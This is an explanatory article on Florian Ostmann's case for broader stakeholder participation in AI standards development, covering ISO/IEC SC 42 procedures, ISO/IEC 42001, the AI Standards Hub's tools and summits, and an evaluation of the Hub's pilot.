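# Florian Ostmann on broadening stakeholder participation in AI standards development

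## Who is Florian Ostmann, and who writes AI standards?

AI standards are documents that set out agreed requirements or guidance for people who build, test, buy or manage artificial intelligence. Experts write them in committees run by standards bodies, which include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and, in the UK, the British Standards Institution (BSI). Florian Ostmann, a policy researcher in London, argues that AI standards will work only if civil society, academics, small firms and regulators help write them alongside large companies. Civil society here means organizations outside government and business, such as charities, consumer groups, trade unions and rights groups.

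Ostmann did most of this work at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, first as head (according to a biography in MIT Sloan Management Review) and later as director of AI governance and regulatory innovation. He led the institute's share of the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative launched in October 2022 to inform people about AI standards and help them take part in the writing. On 25 March 2026 the London School of Economics announced his appointment as a Distinguished Policy Fellow in its Data Science Institute, where he will help run an annual forum on AI and the social sciences (LSE, 2026). The announcement didn't name a successor at the Hub, and the page for the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025), since updated with Ostmann's new post, lists people from all three founding partners (the Turing, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory)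 but describes none of them as the Hub's head. His LSE staff profile, *Dr Florian Ostmann*, mentions a doctorate from University College London, a good deal of work on AI in financial services, and a past contribution to an ethics initiative of the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards.

### What a standard is

In October 2023 Ostmann took part in a workshop on AI standards at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. Another speaker there described standards as "voluntary codes of best practice that companies adhere to", in the wording of Digital Watch's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023), a machine-generated summary of the session. This works as a first definition, but it omits how people agree on the text of a standard and what happens when lawmakers use it in a law.

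A law binds everyone it covers and courts enforce it, whereas a standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law gives it force. A standard's authority comes from the agreement of the people and countries that took part in making it, rather than from a parliament that answers to voters. Readers also usually have to buy a standard, unlike a law.

ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers AI management systems, which are sets of policies and procedures inside an organization rather than software. The standard requires an organization to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. It applies to organizations of any size that provide or use AI. It does not set a minimum accuracy for a medical model or prohibit a particular use of face recognition. ISO (2023) sells the 51-page standard for 225 Swiss francs.

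### How ISO/IEC 42001 came to publication

The committee that wrote it, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), is a subcommittee of the joint technical committee that ISO and IEC run on information technology. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute provides its administrative support as secretariat. By its plenary meeting in October 2023, 37 countries belonged to SC 42 as participating members and 23 as observers, and about 250 delegates and experts took part, according to its *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024). The committee had published 20 documents by then. In July 2026, it had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

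The procedure is in the Directives, a rulebook that ISO/IEC (2026) have just reissued. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026), the new edition would take effect on 5 October 2026, so ISO/IEC 42001 was approved under older rules, and some details below may have differed then. The voting thresholds were the same, as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22's *Ballot Information* (2023), the record of a vote in the sister committee for programming languages, shows both figures in use in March 2023.

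A project begins with a proposal from a national standards body, another committee, or certain outside organizations. The participating members then vote, normally within 12 weeks, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries in favour must also commit experts to the work. A vote against the proposal isn't counted if the country gives no reason for it. Proposals for management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, need an additional justification.

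A working group, a smaller body of experts within the committee, drafts the standard. SC 42's working group 1 drafted ISO/IEC 42001, as the draft reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) shows. Experts from national bodies take part in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their country, and the group works by consensus. The committee then sends the draft to all its members for at least eight weeks of comment and must respond to every comment. The committee's leaders can skip this round if they think the experts already agree.

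The Directives define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition" on a matter of substance from any important section of the interests concerned. The leaders of the committee, chiefly its chair, decide whether consensus exists. They also decide, case by case, which interests count as concerned and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. Otherwise, they record the objection and carry on. Objectors can appeal. The chair's judgement therefore has much influence at the stage when the content of a standard is still easy to change.

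Formal voting comes next. At the enquiry stage, every national body in ISO and IEC has 12 weeks to vote, including those that do not belong to the committee. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do votes against that arrive without technical comments. The second condition can be harder to meet. If all 37 participating members of 2023 had voted and nobody else had, ten votes against would have blocked a draft that 27 countries, or 73%, supported. Most ballots are less divided. In the programming-languages vote, for example, all 16 participating members that voted were in favour.

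ISO/IEC 42001 reached the enquiry stage in 2022. Late that year, a post on the AI Standards Hub website made a last call for public comments, which readers could submit through BSI's site. Members of the public could so comment on the draft without joining a committee, though BSI would cast the UK's vote.

A draft that passes the enquiry stage and needs no technical changes can now go straight to publication, but ISO/IEC 42001 went to a second vote. The cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), lists the voting period as 6 October to 1 December 2023, which is eight weeks rather than the six allowed under the present rules. The thresholds are the same as before, but countries can only accept or reject the text, and technical comments are held for the next revision. The approval stage closed on 2 December. Standards Australia's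 *Information technology* (2023), a catalogue entry, gives the publication date as 18 December.

The current rules allow a project 36 months to reach the final vote, with one extension of up to a year. Someone who wants to influence a standard may therefore have to attend meetings for three years or more, and the early ones matter most.

### Two ways into SC 42

Individuals cannot join SC 42 on their own. A working group's convenor may invite a guest to at most two meetings. After that, the guest needs a national body or a recognized outside organization as a sponsor.

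People usually take part through their country's standards body, which runs a "mirror" committee that follows the international one. In the UK this is BSI's committee on AI, ART/1. India's is LITD 30, whose members give their views on SC 42's drafts, according to BIS, the Indian standards body. Luxembourg's has 28 delegates and covers European as well as international work. Members of a mirror committee comment on drafts and settle a national position, and the standards body may nominate some of them as experts to the working groups. The Directives require national bodies to take account of all relevant interests at home, and encourage them to abstain if they have no national consensus. Each national body chooses its experts under its own internal rules.

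The other route is liaison, a status that lets an organization take part without belonging to a national delegation. SC 42 has 26 organizations in category A, which work with the whole committee. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards, but also the European Commission, the OECD and several industry associations. Three more are in category C, which gives access to a single working group: the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Parliament and the TIC Council, a trade body for testing and certification firms. (Category B, for intergovernmental organizations that only want to stay informed, is empty.)

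| Route | What a participant can do | Vote | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| National committee, such as ART/1 | Comment on drafts and shape the national position; draft text in a working group if nominated | One per country, cast by the national body | Usually the expert's employer |
| Category A liaison | Attend committee meetings, comment, propose new standards, send experts who may lead projects | None | The organization, or its funders |
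| Category C liaison | Help draft in one working group, but not lead it | None | The organization, or its funders |

Liaison organizations must be not-for-profit and international in their aims, with a process for consulting the people they speak for. Category A also requires a membership open across the world or a broad region. A charity that works only in Britain therefore has to go through ART/1. Organizations must apply to each committee separately and win a two-thirds vote of its participating members. Some ISO and IEC committees have turned down ECOS, an environmental group that specializes in standards, along with the trade union confederation and Small Business Standards, according to *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report to the European Commission led by ECOS. The trade union confederation and Small Business Standards do have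 liaison status with SC 42.

Members of a national committee help decide their country's vote, but the country may end up voting against their view. A liaison organization can comment in its own name, and the committee writing the standard must treat those comments as it would a country's, but the organization cannot vote against a draft. An organization with enough people would benefit from using both routes.

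Dues from national bodies cover most of the cost of the ISO and IEC offices in Geneva, but the larger expense for a participant is time and travel. According to ECOS, the system relies heavily on companies that are willing to pay for their employees' hours because the resulting standard affects their market. A charity or union sells nothing that would earn the money back. Public funds cover part of the expense. The European Commission reports in *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of questions and answers on standards for the EU's AI Act, that a fellowship scheme called StandICT.eu has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts. That averages about €8,000 each, for work on all kinds of digital standards.

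### Why voluntary documents matter

Buyers can make a standard binding by contract. A hospital that wants assurance about a supplier of AI software can write ISO/IEC 42001 into its tender, and a supplier that signs the contract has to comply. SC 42 later published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify AI management systems, so a buyer can ask for a certificate instead of checking the supplier's procedures itself.

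Regulators also refer to standards, sometimes years after the committee has finished. Readers of ISO/IEC 42001's final draft were asked on its cover to consider that national regulations might one day refer to the text. Members of the World Trade Organization have to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, so a standard may end up in the rules of a country that took no part in drafting it.

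Standards have their clearest legal effect in the European Union. A harmonized standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers, and the authorities have to prove otherwise. Companies can show compliance in other ways, but few will want to give up that protection.

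For the AI Act, this work belongs to JTC 21, a joint committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. In July 2026 it had 18 published standards and 35 in development. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's documents where they suit European law. CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition from May 2026, but it does not give its users the presumption of conformity. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard, which came out in 2026 as EN 18286. EN 18286 has no special legal effect until the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal.

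JTC 21's experts write its drafts, and they apply for their seats through the same national bodies that send people to SC 42. Commission officials attend the meetings to check that the drafts stay in line with the Act.

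## Why does Ostmann want more than industry at the table?

Ostmann chaired a session at the Internet Governance Forum in October 2023, where he presented the AI Standards Hub and explained why groups other than companies should sit on standards committees. Digital Watch has published the transcript.

Ostmann's argument starts from the UK government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which set out five general principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. He likened them to the OECD's AI principles. A principle that AI should be fair doesn't give a bank a method for testing a lending model, or a figure for how large a gap between groups of applicants is too large. Ostmann said standards can fill in such details and so "make those principles meaningful in a given context".

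The people who write the detail therefore decide much of what a principle means in practice. Ostmann pointed out that many groups have relevant views or interests that AI standards affect, including civil society and consumer groups, regulators, academic researchers, and companies large and small. Industry already sees the value of taking part. Aurelie Jacquet, who chaired Australia's national committee on AI standards, told the same session that she had worked in financial services when new regulation followed the financial crisis. She pushed for Australia to join ISO's work on AI partly to make sure that industry would inform future rules.

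The process is open to all these groups in principle, which Ostmann contrasted with how regulators make rules. In practice, he said, civil society is less present than industry, and start-ups and SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises) are less present than large companies. He gave no figures. Nikita Bhangu, head of digital standards policy at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, agreed that large companies often represent industry, although most British technology companies are SMEs that employ no standards expert.

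The contrast with regulators is too generous to standards bodies. Regulators in Britain and the United States routinely publish draft rules and take comments from anyone, much as BSI did with ISO/IEC 42001. A standards committee also offers a chance to help write the text, but outsiders may struggle to get it. According to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2023), private companies have more decision-making power by design, because they make up most of the membership of national standards bodies, and working practices tend to be secretive and rather hostile to outsiders. JTC 21, for instance, did not publish the names of its members. Holly Hamblett of Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, said from the audience in 2023 that such groups are often unwelcome in standards work.

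Ostmann's central claim is that AI standards will be "effective and fit for purpose" only if they take in all these perspectives. He argued that the groups with less experience therefore need help to gain knowledge and skills, and perhaps to coordinate with one another. Inexperience is common. When a BSI speaker asked the people in the room whether any had helped develop a standard, nobody had. According to the AI Standards Hub, a survey of more than 300 people before its launch found great interest in standards, but most had very little experience of them.

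But training only helps people who have the time to use it. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #44 Building Trust with Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2024) records a later session, in Riyadh, where a participant from India described three years of work on blockchain standards. The participant said people stayed away because the work was unpaid and took too long, not because they thought it unimportant. Ostmann agreed, and said the Hub could probably do the most good by making it easier to contribute. If CEPS is right about the committees, the standards bodies also have to make some of the changes.

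### What each group could add

At the 2023 session Ostmann named the groups but said little about what each would bring. Hamblett was more specific about consumer organizations. Many handle complaints, so they hear how products affect users, and many also test products and services themselves. Suppose a committee is drafting a standard for customer-service chatbots. Complaints might show that customers with unusual problems never reach a human, and tests might show that some chatbots already break consumer law. A developer could miss both problems, particularly if it counts every conversation that ends without a human as a success.

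This evidence has gaps because some people never complain, and complaints arrive only after a product is on sale. Hamblett also warned that consumer groups do not all want the same thing. But she argued that lawmakers and standards bodies tend to bring in consumers at the end, when a problem is harder to fix.

Other civil society groups know about harm to people who may not be customers. Yoo Jin Kim of the UN human rights office gave an example in Riyadh from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols. An IETF working group is developing a protocol to help people detect location tags hidden on them. Such tags are a danger in cases of domestic violence. Kim did not say who first raised the problem, but the person being followed didn't buy the tag, so ordinary customer research would be a poor way to find out about the problem.

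Small firms can judge whether a requirement, such as the self-audit in ISO/IEC 42001, is workable for a company with five employees. Jacquet said that larger organizations adopt standards more often, and that ways to make standards suit SMEs were still under discussion.

Regulators know what evidence they would accept from a company, which matters if standards are to support the white paper's principles. They are also short of people. Bhangu described her department's technical team for digital standards as very small.

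Academics can tell a committee when no reliable test exists for something it wants to require. The BSI speaker said researchers have yet to solve the problems of tracing the data behind a model and finding a model's weaknesses. The Hub's launch post lists both academics and civil society among the groups that standards projects lack.

### Better standards, or a right to a say?

The claim that standards need all these perspectives may mean that wider participation improves the content, because newcomers know things the drafters do not. Or it may mean that people have a right to a say in rules that affect them, even if their participation would not change the text.

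The choice between the argument from content and the argument from rights makes a practical difference. If only the content matters, a committee could buy the complaint data, hire a human rights lawyer and keep its membership unchanged. Anyone who believes in a right to a say would not be satisfied with that, and would probably also ask why liaison organizations have no vote. If wider participation slowed a committee down without improving the text, only the argument from rights would still support it.

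Ostmann's words in 2023 mostly support the argument from content, because "effective and fit for purpose" describes how well a standard works. There are hints of the other view when he included groups simply because standards affect their interests, and when he asked the panel how to achieve "equitable involvement".

His later talks make the emphasis on content clearer. In Riyadh in December 2024 he said that standards could not play their part in AI governance if the people who develop them ignored human rights, and that important "pockets of human rights expertise" lie outside industry, especially in civil society. He also argued that AI standards should cover how people use a system as well as its technical properties. For example, a face recognition system might meet every accuracy requirement and still do harm if police use it to watch protesters.

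In July 2025 he spoke again, at a forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* (2025), he asks who must take part for the process to produce suitable standards, and describes civil society as a source of expertise. He also notes that the Global South is proportionally less represented in international standards work. This fits less well with an argument based on expertise, because proportions matter most if representation has value in itself, though absent countries may also have knowledge that the committees lack.

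The Hub's institutional statements are similar. AI Standards Hub's *Participating in standards development* describes broad participation as a precondition for sound, effective standards that "meet societal needs and expectations". Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), a project summary that the Turing submitted on the Hub's behalf, lists the need to integrate human rights expertise alongside wider participation.

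Other writers argue from both expertise and legitimacy. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, doubts that standards bodies have either the expertise or the legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. Hiring a lawyer would supply only the expertise. Ostmann's starting point could support the argument from legitimacy, because a committee that decides what fairness requires is making a choice many people would expect elected lawmakers to make. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, came close to this argument at the WSIS session when he said that technical standards end up regulating how people use technology. Ostmann didn't take the argument that far at any of the three sessions.

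The argument that broader participation improves the content of standards needs evidence, and in 2023 Ostmann gave no example of a standard that was better because a charity or a small firm had helped to write it. Caitlin Kraft-Buchman, who runs the advocacy group Women at the Table, offered an analogy in July 2025. Engineers had built American fighter cockpits for men of a certain size. When the United States decided to admit women as fighter pilots, the engineers had to make the cockpits adjustable, and in her account the planes became more efficient as a result. The example is a good argument for designing with more kinds of people in mind, but a weaker one for giving them seats on a committee, because a new requirement forced the redesign.

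Karen McCabe of the IEEE, the engineers' association, said that when her organization began its work on AI ethics, the volunteers included ethicists, lawyers and civil society groups who had never written a standard. The start was "a little bumpy", and the IEEE had to set up mentoring, but McCabe thought the technical experts had learned from the newcomers too.

She also said that broad human rights principles are hard to turn into requirements an engineer can measure, and that people from different parts of the world interpret them differently, which complicates a process that depends on consensus. One way to reach agreement is to make the wording vaguer. Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* observes that AI standards often cover only a few rights, or replace human rights with terms such as "ethics", "safety" or "trust". Some participants see human rights language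 as too political, according to a document for an ITU advisory group (2026), and handling it clumsily can slow or block a project. Adding a human rights group to a committee may therefore do more to improve the discussion than the text of the standard.

### Too many voices, and some missing bodies

Ashley Casovan, who spoke at the 2023 session, was civil society co-chair of Canada's Data and AI Standards Collaborative, a government initiative to work out which standards the country needs. She said the Collaborative was trying to be extremely inclusive, and the government staff processing the contributions were running short of time. A discussion about every type of AI in every setting also makes it hard to get the right people into the room. She advised deciding which standard is under discussion and then working out who needs to be there. She was not arguing for less inclusion, and was making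 a particular effort to bring in Indigenous groups.

Standards committees, which must answer every comment on a draft, have the same problem. Ostmann did not address this in 2023, but in Riyadh he described an approach that would ease it. The Hub had begun holding one-off workshops where civil society groups answered specific questions about a draft, and the committee could then consider their answers.

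The workshops spare a charity years of meetings and give the committee less to read. But they also let other people choose the questions, so a group that objects to the whole purpose of a standard may never be asked about it. They do more for someone who wants better content than for someone who thinks that affected people should share in the decision.

In 2023, the coordinator of an Internet Governance Forum coalition on internet security standards raised another objection. The session had dealt with bodies that governments recognize, such as ISO, but engineers also write standards in the IETF and the IEEE. The coalition's research had found that governments almost never accept these engineers' standards in their policies. The coordinator said that if the same happens with AI, there will be an official set of standards and another set that makes the technology run, and that the Hub should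 talk to the people who write the second set.

Ostmann called this a really important point. He replied that the presentation had concentrated on certain organizations, but that the Hub was aware of others, including the IETF, and saw it as part of its mission to make those connections and "provide the full picture". He did not say how it would do this. The Hub has since made some contact with the IEEE. In February 2025 it helped organize events in Paris, where an IEEE representative spoke on a panel about the state of AI standards. OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* lists nobody from the IETF on that panel.

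The objection is more serious than the reply suggests, because a consumer group could win a place on an ISO committee and then find that engineers had already settled the matter in a protocol written elsewhere. Each additional standards body also gives a small organization more to follow.

### Which standards will companies use?

Ostmann turned to this difficulty in his closing remarks at the WSIS session in July 2025, where he separated the question of who takes part from that of what standards should contain.

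Ostmann pointed out that it matters which person an organization sends. A company might send an engineer or someone from the team that checks its effect on human rights, and he thought it should sometimes send both. Counting seats by type of organization doesn't capture this difference. He also said that the Hub sometimes avoids the phrase "technical standards" because it puts people off. Some of the most important standards concern management, and people can help write them without a computer science degree.

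On content, Ostmann first noted that the Hub's database held more than 250 AI standards, far more than any charity could follow. Civil society groups had often told the Hub that they would prefer one "horizontal" standard on AI and human rights, applying across all sectors, so that they could put all their effort into a single project. But industry is often more interested in standards for a particular sector or use, and companies might rarely use the horizontal one. Ostmann concluded that having one human rights standard is not enough, and that human rights have to be included in the standards companies will adopt.

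A charity worried about software for screening job applicants might be able to afford to join only one standards project. A general standard on AI and human rights would cover recruitment, along with credit, health care and policing, but recruitment firms might ignore it. They would be more likely to follow a standard for recruitment software, which would not cover the other areas. Ostmann did not say which project the charity should choose.

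A standard's legal position can help a group decide whether to work on it. ISO/IEC 42001 and the main standards for the EU's AI Act are all horizontal, but a broad standard can still succeed if a customer or regulator wants it, because contracts and the law can give companies strong reasons to follow it. European standards are therefore a sensible choice for a group with little time. When Ostmann spoke in Riyadh, the Hub was planning a workshop for civil society on one of them, about risk management.

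The choice is harder for newer technology. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) describes significant ambiguity about what to standardize for advanced AI, when to do it, and which standards bodies should do it. A group also has to commit early, when it is hardest to tell whether anyone will use the result. Past experience is not much help either, because there is little evidence so far that standards developers use the existing guidance on human rights, as the ITU document acknowledges.

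## What keeps people out, and what does the AI Standards Hub do about it?

The AI Standards Hub is the UK's attempt to give newcomers the help that Ostmann says they need. The government promised it in the National AI Strategy of September 2021 and in January 2022 chose the Turing to lead a pilot, according to *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from DCMS, the department then in charge of digital policy. The Turing used roundtables and surveys to find out what people wanted. *UK launches new AI Standards Hub* (2022), a bulletin from the law firm DLA Piper, records that the Turing announced on 12 October 2022 that the Hub was ready to use. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, a government-commissioned review by Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023), puts the seed funding for the pilot at about £1.3 million. The pilot ran for six months, to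 March 2023.

The government also wanted to increase the UK's influence. The AI Standards Hub's *The UK's National AI Strategy* gives the government's position that if the UK doesn't take a larger part in AI standards, other countries may adopt standards that conflict with British values. The same page says that SMEs and civil society organizations have particular trouble navigating the subject. The Hub's four official aims, listed by Taylor and colleagues, concern the "UK AI community", the UK's voice abroad, and support for governance and innovation. None mentions civil society or small firms, although the Hub's description of itself promises both "special consideration". The UK could gain influence without helping charities take part, for example if a large British company sent five more engineers to SC 42.

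### What the partners bring

The Turing contributes researchers who study AI and its governance. During the pilot it also coordinated the work and dealt with the government on the partners' behalf.

BSI can direct a newcomer to the committee that is writing a particular standard. The expertise of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, matters because a requirement that a system be "robust" is of little use until people agree on how to measure robustness. At the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, NPL's speaker said that trustworthiness was difficult to measure because AI depends so much on context, and that some of the assessment would have to be qualitative.

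The Hub now also lists the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks whether firms that sell tests, inspections and certificates are competent. Its addition fits the growing trade in certificates for standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. None of the four organizations exists to represent consumers, workers or small firms, so the Hub has to reach those groups through its activities.

### Four barriers

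In the 2023 session that Digital Watch transcribed, Ostmann said the Hub's founders had asked in the consultations what was holding people back and had heard four main answers.

| What people lacked | What the Hub offers | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Information that is easy to find about which standards exist, which are on the way and which are relevant | A searchable database of standards, and another of AI policies | Reading and understanding the documents |
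| Skills, both in how committees work and in what good practice in AI looks like | Online courses and training events | Getting experience of real negotiations |
| Support from their own organization for the time it takes | Events and contacts that may help them argue for it | Finding and paying for the hours |
| A clear view of which standards matter most and which are missing | Research, and workshops on priorities | Choosing, when experts disagree |

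Ostmann said the Hub had based its four "pillars" of activity on these barriers, but he didn't match each pillar to a barrier. Three of the matches are easy to see, because a database provides information, training builds skills and research can point to priorities. By elimination, the community and collaboration pillar, which covers events and online forums, would address the problem of time.

Events can help a little, because someone who meets people from a similar organization with committee experience may find it easier to persuade a manager that the work is worthwhile. But the manager may still have nobody to spare. The AI Standards Hub acknowledges in its training material that small organizations find it hard to stay involved as well as to start.

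None of the four pillars includes payment for participants' time. Support has gone further elsewhere. Non-profit organizations and the government have supported Australia's experts, according to Digital Watch's machine-generated summary of the 2023 session, and the EU has its StandICT.eu fellowships.

### How the tools work

Ostmann said that, of its tools, the Hub had given the most thought to the standards database. It covers published standards and those still in development, at international and national bodies, and users can search it by keyword or filter it. By the end of the pilot it held 346 entries, but some were for "AI-enabling" standards, which are not specifically about AI. That may be why Ostmann gave a lower figure for AI standards in 2025.

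Users can also follow a standard and receive an update when it moves to a new stage. This is useful because comment periods are short and a small organization is unlikely to check several standards bodies' websites every week. During the pilot, the Hub sent ten such updates and recommended that people comment on four drafts. Users clicked the database's links to drafts on BSI's site 793 times.

Some features are meant to connect people. Members can list the standards they have worked on so that others can ask them questions, and they can review a standard or discuss it on its page. These features depend on experienced people being willing to answer. The second database collects government strategies, laws and other policy documents, which can help users judge whether a regulator is likely to take an interest in a standard.

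The training covers the procedures of standards bodies and good practice in AI. People need both because a lawyer may know a lot about discrimination but not when a committee can still change its text, while a data scientist may know the procedures but little about discrimination. Anyone in the world can use the website, and the Hub and the OECD refer users to each other's collections of tools.

The Hub also gathers opinions on unfinished standards through its events, including the workshops for civil society that Ostmann described in Riyadh. AI Standards Hub's *Events* lists a consultation session on a draft standard that sets basic security requirements for AI systems, from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The draft drew on a UK government code of practice, so the government had a good deal of influence over the text before the session. Newcomers at such an event can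 still find errors or unworkable requirements, but the main choices have probably been made by then.

Regulators have their own standing forum for sharing what they know about the use of standards in AI regulation. Other groups do not attend. The privacy probably makes it easier for a regulator to admit that it doesn't understand a standard, or to ask how another regulator would treat a company that follows it. But it also means that a consumer group can't hear which standards regulators are inclined to rely on, which would help anyone with time for only one project choose which to work on.

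### An invented example: five people and a hiring tool

Suppose a charity with five employees helps disabled people find work. Several clients have failed an automated video interview, and the charity suspects that the software marks people down for long pauses. Its policy officer has heard that standards for such software are being developed. The charity, the drafts and the hours in this example are invented.

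The officer starts with the Hub's database and filters out most of the entries in an afternoon. Two drafts look promising, one a general standard on testing AI for bias and the other about AI in recruitment. Without the database, the officer would have had to search several standards bodies' sites and might have missed one of them. Reading both drafts takes another two days, and they refer to published standards that the charity would have to buy.

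The charity's officer then has to choose between the two. The Hub can offer less help here, though Nala's *Updates from our AI in recruitment and employment workshop series*, which summarizes workshops the Hub has held, would clarify the choice. Many participants wanted standards that would settle disputed ideas such as fairness, and leaned towards general ones. One, who had worked on standards for personnel management, saw an advantage in translating general guidance into the steps that recruiters follow. Others opposed specialized standards, arguing that these would require ethical judgements that standards bodies should not make. An anonymous participant worried about "displacing value-laden decisions with technocratic decisions" without involving the people affected.

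The officer picks the recruitment draft because it is open for comment, and spends a day on the Hub's online courses learning what that stage means and what a committee does with comments. A committee would find it hard to use a complaint that the software is unfair, so the officer writes a proposal instead. Under the draft, developers would compare how often men and women pass the interview. In its proposal, the charity asks for the same comparison between disabled and non-disabled applicants, and for a way to request a human interviewer.

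The officer follows a link from the database to BSI's site and submits the comment there. The Hub has saved the charity some searching, but preparing the comment has taken three days, including calls to clients willing to describe what happened to them. ART/1 can then include the proposal in the UK's position, change it or leave it out.

A committee member may well object that few applicants tell an employer about a disability. If a company has 400 applicants and only eight say they are disabled, one more or one fewer success changes that group's pass rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the comparison would be weak evidence about the software. The charity could suggest that the developer test the product with a larger group of disabled volunteers before selling it, but the officer isn't in the meeting and may never learn of the objection.

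This is a good reason to consider joining ART/1. Through the Hub, the officer finds a member who has worked on a similar standard and asks what the job involves. If it takes two days a month, including reading, that comes to 24 days a year, or 72 over a three-year project. Assuming each employee works 220 days a year, 24 days would be about 2% of the charity's total working time, compared with about 0.002% for a company with 5,000 employees.

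The Hub has made it much quicker to get started, since the officer needed only about a week to find a draft, learn the procedure and comment on it. But it hardly reduces the 72 days. A charity in this position might sensibly stop at the comment, or share a seat with other groups that have the same concern. The Hub's events are a reasonable place to look for partners.

### Two summits and an uncertain budget

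The Hub's largest events so far are its annual Global Summits. It held the first in London on 17 and 18 March 2025 with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. According to the programme (AI Standards Hub, 2025), a panel on human rights included speakers from ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, and Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group that works across Africa. Another session, with speakers from Kenya's standards body and Brazil's software industry, covered why some regions have taken little part in standards work. The second day was mostly about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots.

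The second summit, held in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, focused more on measurement and assurance, meaning the ways an organization can show that its AI works as it should. The programme includes sessions on health care, autonomous vehicles and the security of critical infrastructure (AI Standards Hub, 2026). White (2026), in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, reported that the summit covered the advantages and drawbacks of using industry standards to comply with regulation, a topic that mainly concerns companies.

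Inclusion was still on the agenda in Glasgow. One panel discussed how standards bodies were carrying out the Seoul Statement, a commitment to inclusive AI standards from an international summit in December 2025. Its speakers came from IEC, ISO, ETSI, BSI and a Scottish university. Another session covered human rights, but its panel included no campaigning groups like the three that spoke in London. Neither year's speaker list includes anyone from a consumer organization or a trade union. In-person attendance was by invitation both times, with a live stream for everyone else, so the invented charity could have watched for free but would have had no chance to talk informally with a committee member.

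The Hub's current budget is harder to establish than its programme. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, described the Hub as government-funded in its account of the December 2025 summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had also agreed to pay the consultancy Europe Economics £49,860 for a second evaluation, according to the contract notice on Contracts Finder (2025). In 2023, Taylor and colleagues had recommended planning for the Hub's financial sustainability.

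On 17 June 2026 the government published DSIT's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), a five-year plan covering standards for AI and other digital technologies. DSIT says it will use the Hub, among other means, to address barriers to taking part, but gives no budget for it. The plan also mentions grant schemes, secondments and mentoring to ensure the UK has enough people who can do standards work. A grant that covered 24 days of an employee's time each year would directly address the charity's main difficulty, but DSIT does not say who could apply or how much money there will be. It describes the approach it supports as both inclusive and "industry-led".

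Within weeks, in July, members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to science and technology funding while a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was getting started, according to Computer Weekly. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, expected the reorganization to take 12 months and asked for reassurance about two better-known bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit.

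## Has participation widened?

In July 2023 Taylor and colleagues, of the consultancy Oxford Information Labs, judged the Hub's pilot "extremely successful". People searched the standards database more than 6,000 times in six months, and the Turing counted 801 live attendees at 13 events. But the Hub also wants charities and small firms to help write standards, and the evaluators had much less evidence about that.

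### How the evaluators judged the pilot

DSIT funded the pilot, commissioned the review, surveyed the Hub's users and interviewed 16 of them. The consultants directly questioned only DSIT and the three partners that ran the Hub, using a questionnaire, and read the monitoring reports the partners had written for DSIT. Users may be kinder about a service when its funder is asking, although the survey was anonymous.

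Only 29 people answered the survey, or 3.3% of the 869 account holders. Taylor and colleagues warn that a few answers could change the percentages a lot, and that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. Respondents came from a similar mix of organizations to account holders overall, but they were probably more interested in the Hub.

Respondents answered several questions with a score from one to ten. The evaluators counted six or more as positive, five as neutral and anything lower as negative. The table shows numbers of people, converted from the evaluators' percentages.

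| Statement or question | Answers | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hub's information and resources met expectations | 28 | 17 (61%) | 7 (25%) | 4 (14%) |
| The Hub helps the UK AI community influence and engage in the development of standards | 25 | 17 (68%) | 5 (20%) | 3 (12%) |
| The Hub helps the UK AI community have an internationally recognized voice in standards | 24 | 16 (67%) | 4 (17%) | 4 (17%) |

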